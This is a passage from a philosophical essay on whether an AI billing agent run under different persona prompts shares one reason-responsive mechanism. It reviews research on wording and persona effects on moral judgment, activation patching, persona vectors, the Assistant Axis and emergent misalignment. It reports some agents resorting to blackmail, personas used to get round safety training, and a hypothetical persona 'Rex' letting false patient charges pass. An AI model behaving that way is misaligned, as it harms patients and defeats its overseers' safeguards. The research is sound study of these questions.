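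Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a larger effect when they changed how they asked for the verdict. On a sample of 1,200 cases, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions from the user's message into the system prompt, which adds no fact about who wronged whom. The versions that still required a fixed verdict agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of cases, because the sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, including "no one at fault", which is the easiest to overturn.

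*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs, which bears on whether models are steadier when they have to act than when they judge a stranger. In one job, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape. It can enter a code to intervene or leave the matter to the humans.

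Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five paraphrases that kept every number and every morally relevant fact, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. With severity held fixed, paraphrasing changed how often a model took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points. Chance can't explain this, because the standard error of a rate based on 100 runs is at most five points. But this is the largest gap among many comparisons, not a typical one, and they chose scenarios in which both courses are defensible. A person who finds two options about equally good may also choose between them for a trivial reason, but it is troubling that the same wording leads the model to the same choice nearly every time.

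When a decision depends on a label or a turn of phrase, the process behind it is responding to something that isn't a reason. The process may still respond to reasons as well, just as a juror can be swayed by both the order of the speeches and the evidence. A tester can use the size of the wording effect as a baseline. If rewording prompt A shifts the billing agent's decisions by 20 points, then a 20-point difference between A and C doesn't show that the persona matters.

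### Changes in the facts

A study of 22 models, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changes features of a case that are known to affect human moral judgment. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Up to three variations accompany each dilemma:

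- A *consequentialist* variation spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing greater loss of life.
- An *emotional* variation describes the victims' suffering vividly.
- A *relational* variation replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages become "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer put each version to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. Averaging over these removes much of the noise that Oh and Demberg had found. They then measured the shift

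shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that had strongly favoured keeping the rule moved about as far as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek moved more.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the relational variation had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by the emotional (10.5) and the consequentialist (8.3), whereas most of the models responded most strongly to the consequentialist variation. Models that agreed more with people on the original cases also didn't necessarily respond to the variations as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the original cases, but its shifts under the emotional variation correlated with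 people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.20. Correlations over so few dilemmas are rough, but they suggest that watching what an agent usually decides is a poor way for the hospital to learn what would change the agent's decisions.

The relational variation is the best evidence that the models are responding to reasons, because it adds the fact that the hostages are your family, and many people think such facts affect what you should do. The other two variations are more doubtful evidence. Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write the variations with instructions to keep the outcomes and the number of people the same and to change only what stands out, so much of the added text describes the same facts more forcefully. The models' largest shift was in response to a variation that may have added little new information.

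Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes, so we can't say how much an added detail about, for example, the hostages' shoes would have changed the answers. Trivial edits had little effect on the Reddit cases, which suggests that such a detail wouldn't have changed them much, though the models and cases were different.

Libert and colleagues use a stricter check, under which an agent should switch decisions at most once as the harm grows. Their five levels of severity run from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. An agent that intervened in a moderate spill but ignored a worse one would lack the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. The study's other conditions for a coherent policy were that a model decide consistently across paraphrases, avoid near coin-flips, and not choose an option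 that everyone involved would reject. Across the three jobs, none of the nine models met all of the conditions. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another.

### Changes of persona

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tests how much a model's answers to moral questions depend on the persona it plays. The study gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology with 30 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas. The repetition shows how steady a model's answers are while it plays one persona.

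The standard deviation between different personas' average answers to the same question, averaged over all questions, was between 0.66 and 1.04 points, depending on the model. Repeated answers by a single persona varied much less, by about 0.3 points for Grok 4 and about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model, therefore varied some 70 times as much between personas as within one. A company that looked only at repeated answers by one persona might wrongly expect the model to be hard to influence.

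Costa and colleagues infer that steadiness, meaning how consistently a model responds when the same prompt is repeated, comes from post-training, while susceptibility to personas comes from pretraining. This would fit the idea that post-training refines one character among the many that a pretrained network can write. But they infer it from differences among finished models, not from comparing a model before and after post-training. Even a model that always responds the same way to a repeated prompt might respond differently when somebody rewords the persona.

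Personas seem to have less effect on who gets the blame. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality, and put them in the system prompts of four models. The models judged 131 everyday disputes on a scale from 1 (blame the person who posted the dispute) to 5 (blame the others). In three of the four models, the average for every group of personas was below 3, so these models tended to blame the poster whichever group the persona belonged to. Politics and personality made the most difference. Libertarian-left personas blamed the poster least, and authoritarian-right personas most.

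An average over 131 disputes can hide reversals in individual cases. More importantly, these characters are demographic sketches, and none has been told to put money before other people. If a 60-year-old Brazilian with an agreeable personality reaches much the same verdicts as the plain assistant, that is weak evidence that Rex will too.

There is less evidence about agents that act. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues on models that could resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed how likely it was to blackmail more than removing the explicit conflict over its goals did. In this experiment, the name, which is a setting, had a larger effect than the goal conflict, which is at least partly a fact about the situation.

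### Crossing the facts with the personas

A persona can change a model's decisions without changing how the model responds to reasons. A model playing a strict clerk may query more bills than one playing an easygoing clerk, while both query more when the record shows that a treatment never happened. To find out whether a persona also changes the response to reasons, a tester has to try every change in reasons with every persona.

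Take the simplest version for the billing agent, with two prompts and one fact. Let F(s, f) be the share of runs in which the agent flags the charge under system prompt s, with f = 1 if the patient never had the treatment and f = 0 if she did. The agent's response to the fact under prompt s is

D(s) = F(s, 1) − F(s, 0)

From the four rates, the tester can calculate three quantities:

- Main effect of the reason: ½[D(A) + D(C)]
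- Main effect of the persona: ½[F(A, 0) + F(A, 1)] − ½[F(C, 0) + F(C, 1)]
- Interaction: D(A) − D(C)

The main effect of the reason is how much the missing treatment changes the agent's conduct on average. The main effect of the persona is how much more often the agent flags charges under A than under C, whatever the record contains. The interaction is how much the effect of the missing treatment differs between A and C.

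A tester should also write several paraphrases of each prompt, as Libert and colleagues did with their scenarios, and calculate D for each paraphrase.

| Result | What the hospital can conclude |
|---|---|
| D is large and about equal under A and C, but the agent flags more under A | The personas respond alike to this reason and differ in how readily they flag |
| D is large under A and close to zero under C | Good conduct under A is poor evidence about C |
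| D is close to zero under both | The agent shows no response to this reason under either prompt |
| D varies as much between paraphrases of C as between A and C | The difference can't safely be put down to the persona |

The interaction matters most because Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what would change a decision and depends little on how often the agent makes it. If D is as large under C as under A, the hospital can judge how the agent handles this reason without deciding whether the prompt belongs to the mechanism, because the verdict is the same either way. If D is large under A and zero under C, the silent agent would still count as responsive on the weights-only view, even though it responds only under another prompt. A partial interaction matters less, because weak reactivity requires only one success, and Rex may respond far less than the assistant does and still meet that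 requirement.

A study that reports only main effects can miss interactions between persona and scenario. *Measure what Matters* (2025) examined models' answers to workplace-style judgment tests and attributed 38.93 per cent of the variance to the scenario and only 3.75 per cent to the persona. Personas could matter more than their 3.75 per cent share, because the remaining 57 per cent includes any interaction between persona and scenario, along with everything else the analysis left out. If two personas responded to every fact in opposite ways, their average answers could still be identical, and the persona's share of the variance would then be zero.

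Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring an interaction in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They gave 10,000 crash scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under 14 personas in opposed pairs, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. For each persona, they estimated how much nine features of the scenario, including the number of people and their social status, affected the choice. These estimates serve as D, so the difference between two personas' estimates is an interaction.

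The distance between each pair of personas is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. For GPT-4o, this distance reached 0.48 between the conservative and progressive personas and was much smaller for the other pairs. Without a persona, GPT-4o tended to save people of higher status, but the progressive persona reversed that preference. In the original experiment, conservative and progressive human participants made similar choices.

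A one-line persona can reverse the effect of a fact. It is much less clear whether the persona made the model better or worse at responding to reasons, because social status is arguably not a reason to save someone. The data may also be flawed, because Kim and colleagues generated their scenarios by Takemoto's method, in which Oh and Demberg found the imbalance between labels. If the imbalance carried over, a persona that only made the model favour the other label would appear to have changed the model's values. I worry about this most for Llama 2, because Oh and Demberg found that it chose by label.

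Sauter and Schirmer deliberately produced an interaction by altering the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They first recorded the activations as the model read each dilemma with and without a variation. They then subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the variation had changed the answer. The result was a direction that represents the variation's influence. They added a multiple α of this direction to the activations while the model answered 32 new dilemmas. At α = −5 the variations lost their effect or began to work in reverse, and at α = 5 their effect grew. The model's scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

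For comparison, Sauter and Schirmer left the activations alone and used a system prompt that told the model to disregard or emphasise the variation. The prompt had less effect than the strongest steering in every case but one. When told to disregard the stated benefits of breaking a rule, the model did so even more thoroughly than under steering. The weights and the dilemma stayed the same, but the instruction removed the model's response to a consideration by changing how much it counted. This doesn't show whether persona prompts work through similar internal directions. The study covered only one small model and a few dozen dilemmas, and Sauter and Schirmer found it hard to write prompts that worked reliably across scenarios.

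An interaction measured in percentages can also be misleading if one persona hardly ever acts. Suppose a reason multiplies the odds of acting by the same factor for two agents, raising one agent's probability of acting from 50 to 73 per cent and the other's from 2 to about 5 per cent. The first change looks far larger, although the effect on the odds is the same. Rex might barely react to a false charge of $40 because he rarely flags anything to begin with.

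Making the false charge more serious in steps, as Libert and colleagues did with the chemical spill, would show whether Rex merely has a higher threshold for speaking up than the assistant. If he stays silent at every step, his low starting rate is much less likely to explain his silence.

None of these experiments uses the whole design. Libert and colleagues cross paraphrases with severity but don't vary the persona. Kim and colleagues vary the persona and the facts but not the wording of the persona prompt. Costa and colleagues don't vary the facts of a case.

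### What a recorded answer leaves out

A change of decision is good evidence of reactivity. If the billing agent flags more charges when the treatment never took place, and paraphrasing the record has no such effect, then the missing treatment affects what the agent does. The agent must also have registered in some way that the treatment didn't take place.

An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to recognize a reason (receptivity) or failed to act on it (reactivity). So we learn least from recorded decisions about receptivity, which is the more demanding condition.

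Most tests make it too easy for a model to recognize what is morally relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models and found that all but one judged the models at least partly by their verdicts. By their assessment, only one made the model find the morally relevant details in raw information, while the others picked those details out in advance. A model given a dilemma about hostages is told what is at stake, but the billing agent has to notice that line 14 of a bill has no counterpart in a treatment record. Snoswell and colleagues also think that current models understand moral considerations far better than they act on them. If so, a model's silence is particularly weak evidence that it saw nothing wrong.

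Half of the questions that Costa and colleagues used are about recognising moral reasons, since they ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. One persona lowered the models' average scores on all five of the questionnaire's moral foundations, including harm and fairness. A model playing this character may be worse at recognising moral reasons, or it may equally be good at portraying someone who recognises them poorly.

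A model's explanation of a decision it has already made may not describe what led to that decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected many models' reasons for their choices in 640 versions of the crash dilemma and had another model sort those reasons into 16 types. Models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, but appealed more to good outcomes when they decided first and explained afterwards.

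Every model gave more outcome-based reasons when the two groups differed in size than when they were equal. This makes sense, because a model can choose to save the larger group only when one group is larger. The result is some evidence that the reasons models state follow an understandable pattern.

The tester could check whether Rex recognises the false charge by keeping prompt C and asking, in a separate set of runs, whether anything in the record conflicts with the bill. A correct answer would show that this configuration can detect the mismatch. But the question directs attention to the mismatch, so Rex might find it when asked and still miss it during routine billing.

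## Whether the same internal computation runs under different prompts

If Rex lets a false charge through, his answers alone don't show whether the process that produced them also runs under prompt A. Researchers can look for that process inside an open model, where they can read and overwrite every activation. We could then say that two runs share a mechanism if the same parts of the network perform the same function in both. An experimenter can identify those parts before anyone has a view on Rex's responsibility, so we are less tempted to pick the mechanism that gives the verdict we want, as Fischer seemed to do with Jim.

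### When a part belongs to a mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if the part and the behaviour are mutually manipulable. That is, intervening on the part changes the behaviour, and intervening on the behaviour changes the part.

A component belongs to the mechanism for flagging charges only if changing it affects what the billing agent flags and it changes when the agent checks a bill. The hospital's electricity supply doesn't qualify, because cutting it stops the agent from flagging charges, but giving the agent a suspicious bill doesn't change the mains voltage. A counter that logs each bill doesn't qualify either, because it changes when the agent works, but resetting it doesn't affect what the agent flags.

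Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that nobody could carry out the experiments this criterion requires. On the standard account, an ideal intervention on one thing to test its effect on another must not also change the second thing by a separate route. But because a whole is made up of its parts, an intervention on its behaviour is also an intervention on some of those parts.

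Gualtiero Piccinini replies in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* that scientists routinely change the input to a whole system and detect a change in a part, and that Craver defined his own notion of an ideal intervention to suit parts and wholes. A philosopher commenting on Piccinini's post objects that relaxing the standard for an ideal intervention in this way makes the criterion empty, because we would already have to know that something was a working part before we could tell which interventions were allowed.

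This may be a serious problem for a definition of mechanisms, but it is less serious for a method of finding their parts. A tester can change the treatment record, which lies outside the network, and separately overwrite one component's output. She already knows from the model's design that the component is part of the network, so she only has to find out whether it contributes to the flag.

### Activation patching and circuits

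The main technique for finding out is activation patching. For the billing agent under prompt A, it would go like this:

1. Run the agent on a record showing that the patient never had the treatment, and save the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a matching record showing that she did have the treatment. Researchers call this the corrupted run, although the record in it can be perfectly ordinary. The two records should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.
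3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the agent's choice moves towards its choice in the clean run.
5. Undo the change and do the same for the next component.

Let m be the probability that the agent flags the charge minus the probability that it sends the bill unflagged. The effect of the patched component is

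recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If m is 0.8 in the clean run, −0.8 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, the recovery is 0.8 / 1.6, or one half.

Patching a component has no effect if its output was the same in both runs. A high score therefore shows that changing the record changes the component's output, and that changing this output changes the choice. These are the two directions in Craver's criterion.

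Patching a large model one component at a time takes too long, so researchers often estimate each component's effect from the slope of m with respect to its activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that one such method scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Researchers then assemble the components into a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treat the network as a graph whose nodes are feed-forward networks and attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention stage). A circuit is a small part of this graph that is responsible for a behaviour. To find one, researchers average each connection's score over many examples and keep the connections that score highest. They then disable everything else, usually by fixing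 it at its corrupted values, and calculate

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where "full" is the whole model and "empty" is the model with every connection disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, and researchers generally aim for at least 0.8.

In the billing example, the clean and corrupted records differ by a reason change while the prompt stays fixed, so the circuit is the route by which the missing treatment affects the agent's choice. This is close to what Fischer and Ravizza want from a mechanism. The values passing through a circuit can vary with the record, so describing the mechanism as a circuit also avoids the problem with the narrowest description, under which no reason could ever vary.

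If Rex is equally silent whatever the record contains, m will be about the same in both runs, so there will be no difference to recover. The tester can still copy activations from the agent under A into a run under C. If copying one component's output makes Rex flag the charge, the later stages under C can use the signal, so the fault is probably earlier. If much the same signal is already present at that stage and Rex stays silent, the fault is probably later. This would help distinguish a failure of receptivity from a failure of reactivity, which Rex's silence alone can't do.

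### Circuits under different wordings

Early results suggested that language models use many of the same components for different tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. In the second, it named the colour of an object in a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads.

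A later study by Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit for the Mary-and-John task on variants of the prompt. The model reused the circuit, but with additional connections from the input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews both results, warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

Newer work by Rai and colleagues supports the warning. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject but not what counted as the right answer. They then found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and checked whether it was still faithful on another variant of the same task, allowing for noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

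When a circuit transfers between two prompts in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or two different mechanisms may overlap. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small on the choice between singular and plural verbs. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. Both models are tiny by current standards, but Rai and colleagues also saw variation in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

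The differences can matter for performance. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 in English words, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian. Models whose circuit for English words overlapped more with their circuit for digits did better on the English sums (correlation 0.75).

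On individual sums, a model almost always got the answer wrong when it made little use of its digit circuit, but using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. Similarly, suppose a tester finds the components that detect a mismatch between bill and record under A. If they are inactive under C, she has some reason to think that Rex misses the mismatch. If they are active, Rex may detect it and send the bill anyway.

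A study of models that grade text comes closer to moral judgment, because grading requires an evaluation. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced the circuits behind such answers in five models. The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no answers shared components, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator, in the middle and later layers, and then split into separate branches for each format. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only yes-or-no answers.

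Disabling the shared components made the models' judgments collapse. In four of the five models, it lowered scores on general knowledge tests no more than disabling randomly chosen components did, and often less. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits little. Circuits found with different wordings overlapped about as much as circuits found from two halves of the same data, and only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields noticeably reduced the overlap.

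If the billing agent works like this, it might evaluate the false charge the same way under A and C and differ only at the last stage, where it selects "flag" or "send". Its receptivity would then depend on shared machinery, and its reactivity on machinery that differs with the prompt. But the result may not carry over to the billing agent, because changing an answer format is a much smaller intervention than giving a model a new character.

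### Personas as directions

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) traces a persona prompt's effect through the network. The first feed-forward layers turn the words naming an identity into a richer representation of it, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. Patching identified eight heads with a large effect on the answer.

Other researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a difference between two averages:

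v = (average activation when the answers show the trait) − (average activation when they don't)

Researchers can steer a model with v, much as Sauter and Schirmer did with the direction they found. They can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along v.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each role. They averaged the activations over the answers that expressed each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference was roughly how much the character resembled the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles the model fully adopted.

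Steering the models slightly away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, Qwen, when prompted to be an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering them towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round their safety training.

Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when a model strayed too far. If h is the activation, v the axis and τ the lowest permitted value along it, the rule is

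h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along v. If v has length one, τ is 3 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 1, the rule adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 3. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above 3, the rule changes nothing. This activation capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' combined scores on four tests of ability.

So a persona can partly be a matter of how far the model is from the assistant along the axis, but that distance doesn't fully describe its character. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

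In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found directions for bad characters by another method. They studied emergent misalignment, the general malice that models can pick up from training on insecure code or other narrow bad behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

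The strongest feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a persona direction also causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models.

These changes came from training, and a prompt doesn't alter the weights. But Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature is also strongly active when a user gives a model a persona to try to get around its safety training. Rex might therefore activate a similar feature in the hospital's ordinary model.

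*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, examined the features whose activity fell most after the bad training. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the assistant persona and is most active on the token that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Yet suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it malicious. The researchers conclude that the toxic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it. They speculate that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one.

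### Whether personas share facts and values

For the false charge, it matters whether Rex and the assistant represent the same facts and whether they evaluate those facts with the same machinery. Two studies from 2026 address these questions more directly than the work on persona directions does.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether playing historical figures changes a model's internal representation of what is true. Prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning all reliably produced the characters' opinions but left those representations mostly unchanged. Emergent misalignment changed them more. If the same holds for Rex, the model under C probably still represents the fact that the patient never had the treatment. Receptivity requires more than this, because the model could represent the fact without treating it as a reason to stop.

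*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads activations, to predict which tasks the default assistant prefers. The same probe also predicted other personas' preferences from their activations, including those of an "evil" persona, which tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed the choices of every persona tested.

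So different characters seem to share a representation of how favourable an option is, even when they favour opposite options. For example, "send the bill" might get the same high score under C that "flag the charge" gets under A.

This is good evidence that personas share a late stage of choosing between options, but weaker evidence about how a model gets from the facts of a case to the score. Rex and the assistant could represent value in the same way but calculate it differently, and a patient's interests would have to affect that calculation.

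### A mood or a switch

A persona direction could work like a mood, changing the threshold for acting but leaving the rest of the mechanism in place. An irritable clerk may still notice false charges and weigh them as she always does, but speak up only about more serious ones. Or the direction could work like a switch between mechanisms. In the first case, conduct under A is evidence about the mechanism that also runs under C. In the second, a different mechanism may be running under C, and the assistant's honesty is weak evidence about Rex.

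To find out whether the same mechanism runs under both prompts, the tester has to trace which components carry the effect of the missing treatment as she steers the model from the assistant towards Rex. A graph of behaviour against steering strength isn't enough. Even if every run switches abruptly from one mechanism to another, the average over thousands of runs will change smoothly when the runs switch at slightly different strengths. An abrupt change doesn't prove there are two mechanisms either, because a single mechanism with a threshold can change its output abruptly, as a thermostat does.

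| Result | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The same components carry the effect throughout, with gradually changing strength | Mood |
| At some point, different components take over | Switch |
| The circuit found under A is faithful under C, and the other way round | Mood |
| Disabling the circuit from A stops the response to the record under A but not under C, and disabling the circuit from C does the reverse | Switch |

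If the effect disappears under C, the tester should strengthen the reason, for example by raising the false charge to $4,000. If the same circuit becomes active again, the mechanism was still there but needed a stronger reason to trigger it. If nothing reactivates the circuit, "a mood at its lowest setting" and "a mechanism switched off" describe the same facts, and neither gives the hospital grounds to rely on Rex.

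For personas that come from a prompt, the evidence leans towards the mood reading. One axis captures much of the variation among hundreds of roles, models keep their internal representation of the truth during role-play, and personas share a representation of preference. OpenAI's finding that some features drive bad conduct and others protect against it fits less well, since it suggests two competing groups of features. But these studies measure directions, and they don't show whether a direction sets the mood of one process or selects between two. To find out, a tester would need to trace the circuit for a moral reason under several personas.

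Lu and colleagues' results also complicate the tester's method. In simulated conversations, the content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Practical questions kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

A distressed letter from a patient who will lose her home is therefore a risky way to test Rex. It gives him a stronger reason to flag the charge, but it may also change his persona, so a change in reasons could have the effect of a change in setting. The tester could instead use a dry note from a caseworker with the same facts, or hold the model at a fixed point on the axis while she varies the reasons. The second method fixes part of the process directly, which nobody can do with a person, but it might also disturb other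 things.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The proposal works best if each behaviour has one circuit. Feldhus and colleagues note that different methods can select different circuits for the same model and task, citing work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) on identifiability, the question of whether the evidence determines a unique circuit. This can happen when two parts of the network carry the same information, because a circuit containing either may reproduce the behaviour. Feldhus and colleagues saw signs of such redundancy in their larger models, where the components stayed much the same but the most important connections varied with the sample of data. As a check, they traced circuits in two models again with a second method and recovered the same shared evaluator.

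Wu and colleagues report that a leading technique finds different circuits in different samples of the same kind of prompt. Their improved version reduces this instability but doesn't remove it. So if the circuits found under A and C share 60 per cent of their connections, a tester also needs to know how much two circuits found under A in different samples share. If that is also about 60 per cent, she has found no difference between the prompts.

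Overlap is a rough guide to whether two circuits perform the same computation. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap, measured as the connections two circuits share divided by all the connections in either, was 0.45 for circuits that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for circuits that transferred in both. Whether a circuit still works under the other prompt is a better test than how many parts the two share.

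A single circuit can be highly faithful even when it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with the questions about objects in boxes and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. A tester who pools runs under A and C and finds one faithful circuit may also have combined two mechanisms.

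A deeper problem is that circuits may be the wrong thing to count. If a new circuit always meant a new mechanism, Wu and colleagues' results would imply that changing the sentence template can replace the mechanism for choosing a verb. Handling two descriptions of a false charge inconsistently would then never count against an agent, which was also the problem with treating every reworded prompt as a new mechanism. A clerk who reads one record in English and another in Spanish probably uses somewhat different parts of her brain, but we would still say she handled both by the same reasoning.

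Sharing components doesn't guarantee the same reasoning, either. De Varda and colleagues point out that their measurements show which units two formats use, but not what procedure those units carry out. Two circuits might carry out the same procedure with different components, or different procedures with many of the same components. We can't use Craver's criterion to tell these cases apart, because it identifies a mechanism's parts only once we have chosen a behaviour to explain. The mechanism for "flagging this false charge" may have different parts from the mechanism for "protecting patients from false charges".

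Most of this work also uses tasks that a model can answer with a word or a number, whereas the billing agent takes many steps to look up a record, compare it with a bill and decide what to do. A tester could still compare two prompts at the stages that matter most for responsibility, when the model detects the mismatch and when it chooses how to respond. This would show how much of the process Rex and the assistant share at each stage, but the tester would have to decide how much overlap counts as the same mechanism.

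## Rules for choosing how finely to divide mechanisms

A rule for what counts as the same mechanism would help the hospital most if it adopted the rule before seeing any results, so that nobody could redraw the boundaries to suit a verdict on Rex. Fischer and Ravizza never wrote such a rule, but philosophers of knowledge have tried to, because reliabilism faces the same generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) calls the theory "radically incomplete" unless it specifies the relevant kind of process. One of the most exact proposals is statistical, which suits a system that a tester can run thousands of times.

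### Beebe's rule

James Beebe proposed the rule in 2004, and *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) explains it in detail before arguing against it. Beebe first requires that processes of one kind solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. He took the idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Beebe leaves out the physical parts because different hardware can run the same procedure.

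Many kinds still meet this condition. For example, if seeing a nearby tree meets it, so does seeing a nearby tree on a Wednesday. To choose among them, Beebe asks which factors change the probability that the process leads to a true belief. The relevant kind has to specify distance and light, which change that probability, but not the day of the week, which presumably doesn't. Beebe calls a kind homogeneous if no further factor divides it into parts with different probabilities, and his rule selects the broadest homogeneous kind to which the process belongs.

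To use the rule for guidance control, we can replace "leads to a true belief" with "responds to a sufficient reason". A factor F is then relevant to a mechanism M when

P(response | M, F) ≠ P(response | M)

Here are some invented figures for the billing agent. Under prompt A it flags 90 per cent of false charges, under B 40 per cent and under C 5 per cent. A makes up 80 per cent of the hospital's use, B 15 per cent and C 5 per cent. The pooled rate is

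0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.7825, or 78.25 per cent

Now take one false charge that the agent let through under C. How responsive its mechanism seems depends on which kind we choose.

| Mechanism | Runs it includes | Rate of flagging false charges |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All runs under A, B and C | 78.25% |
| Configuration | Runs under the exact text of C | 5% |
| Rewordings with equal rates | Runs under C and under every rewording of C that also gives 5% | 5% |

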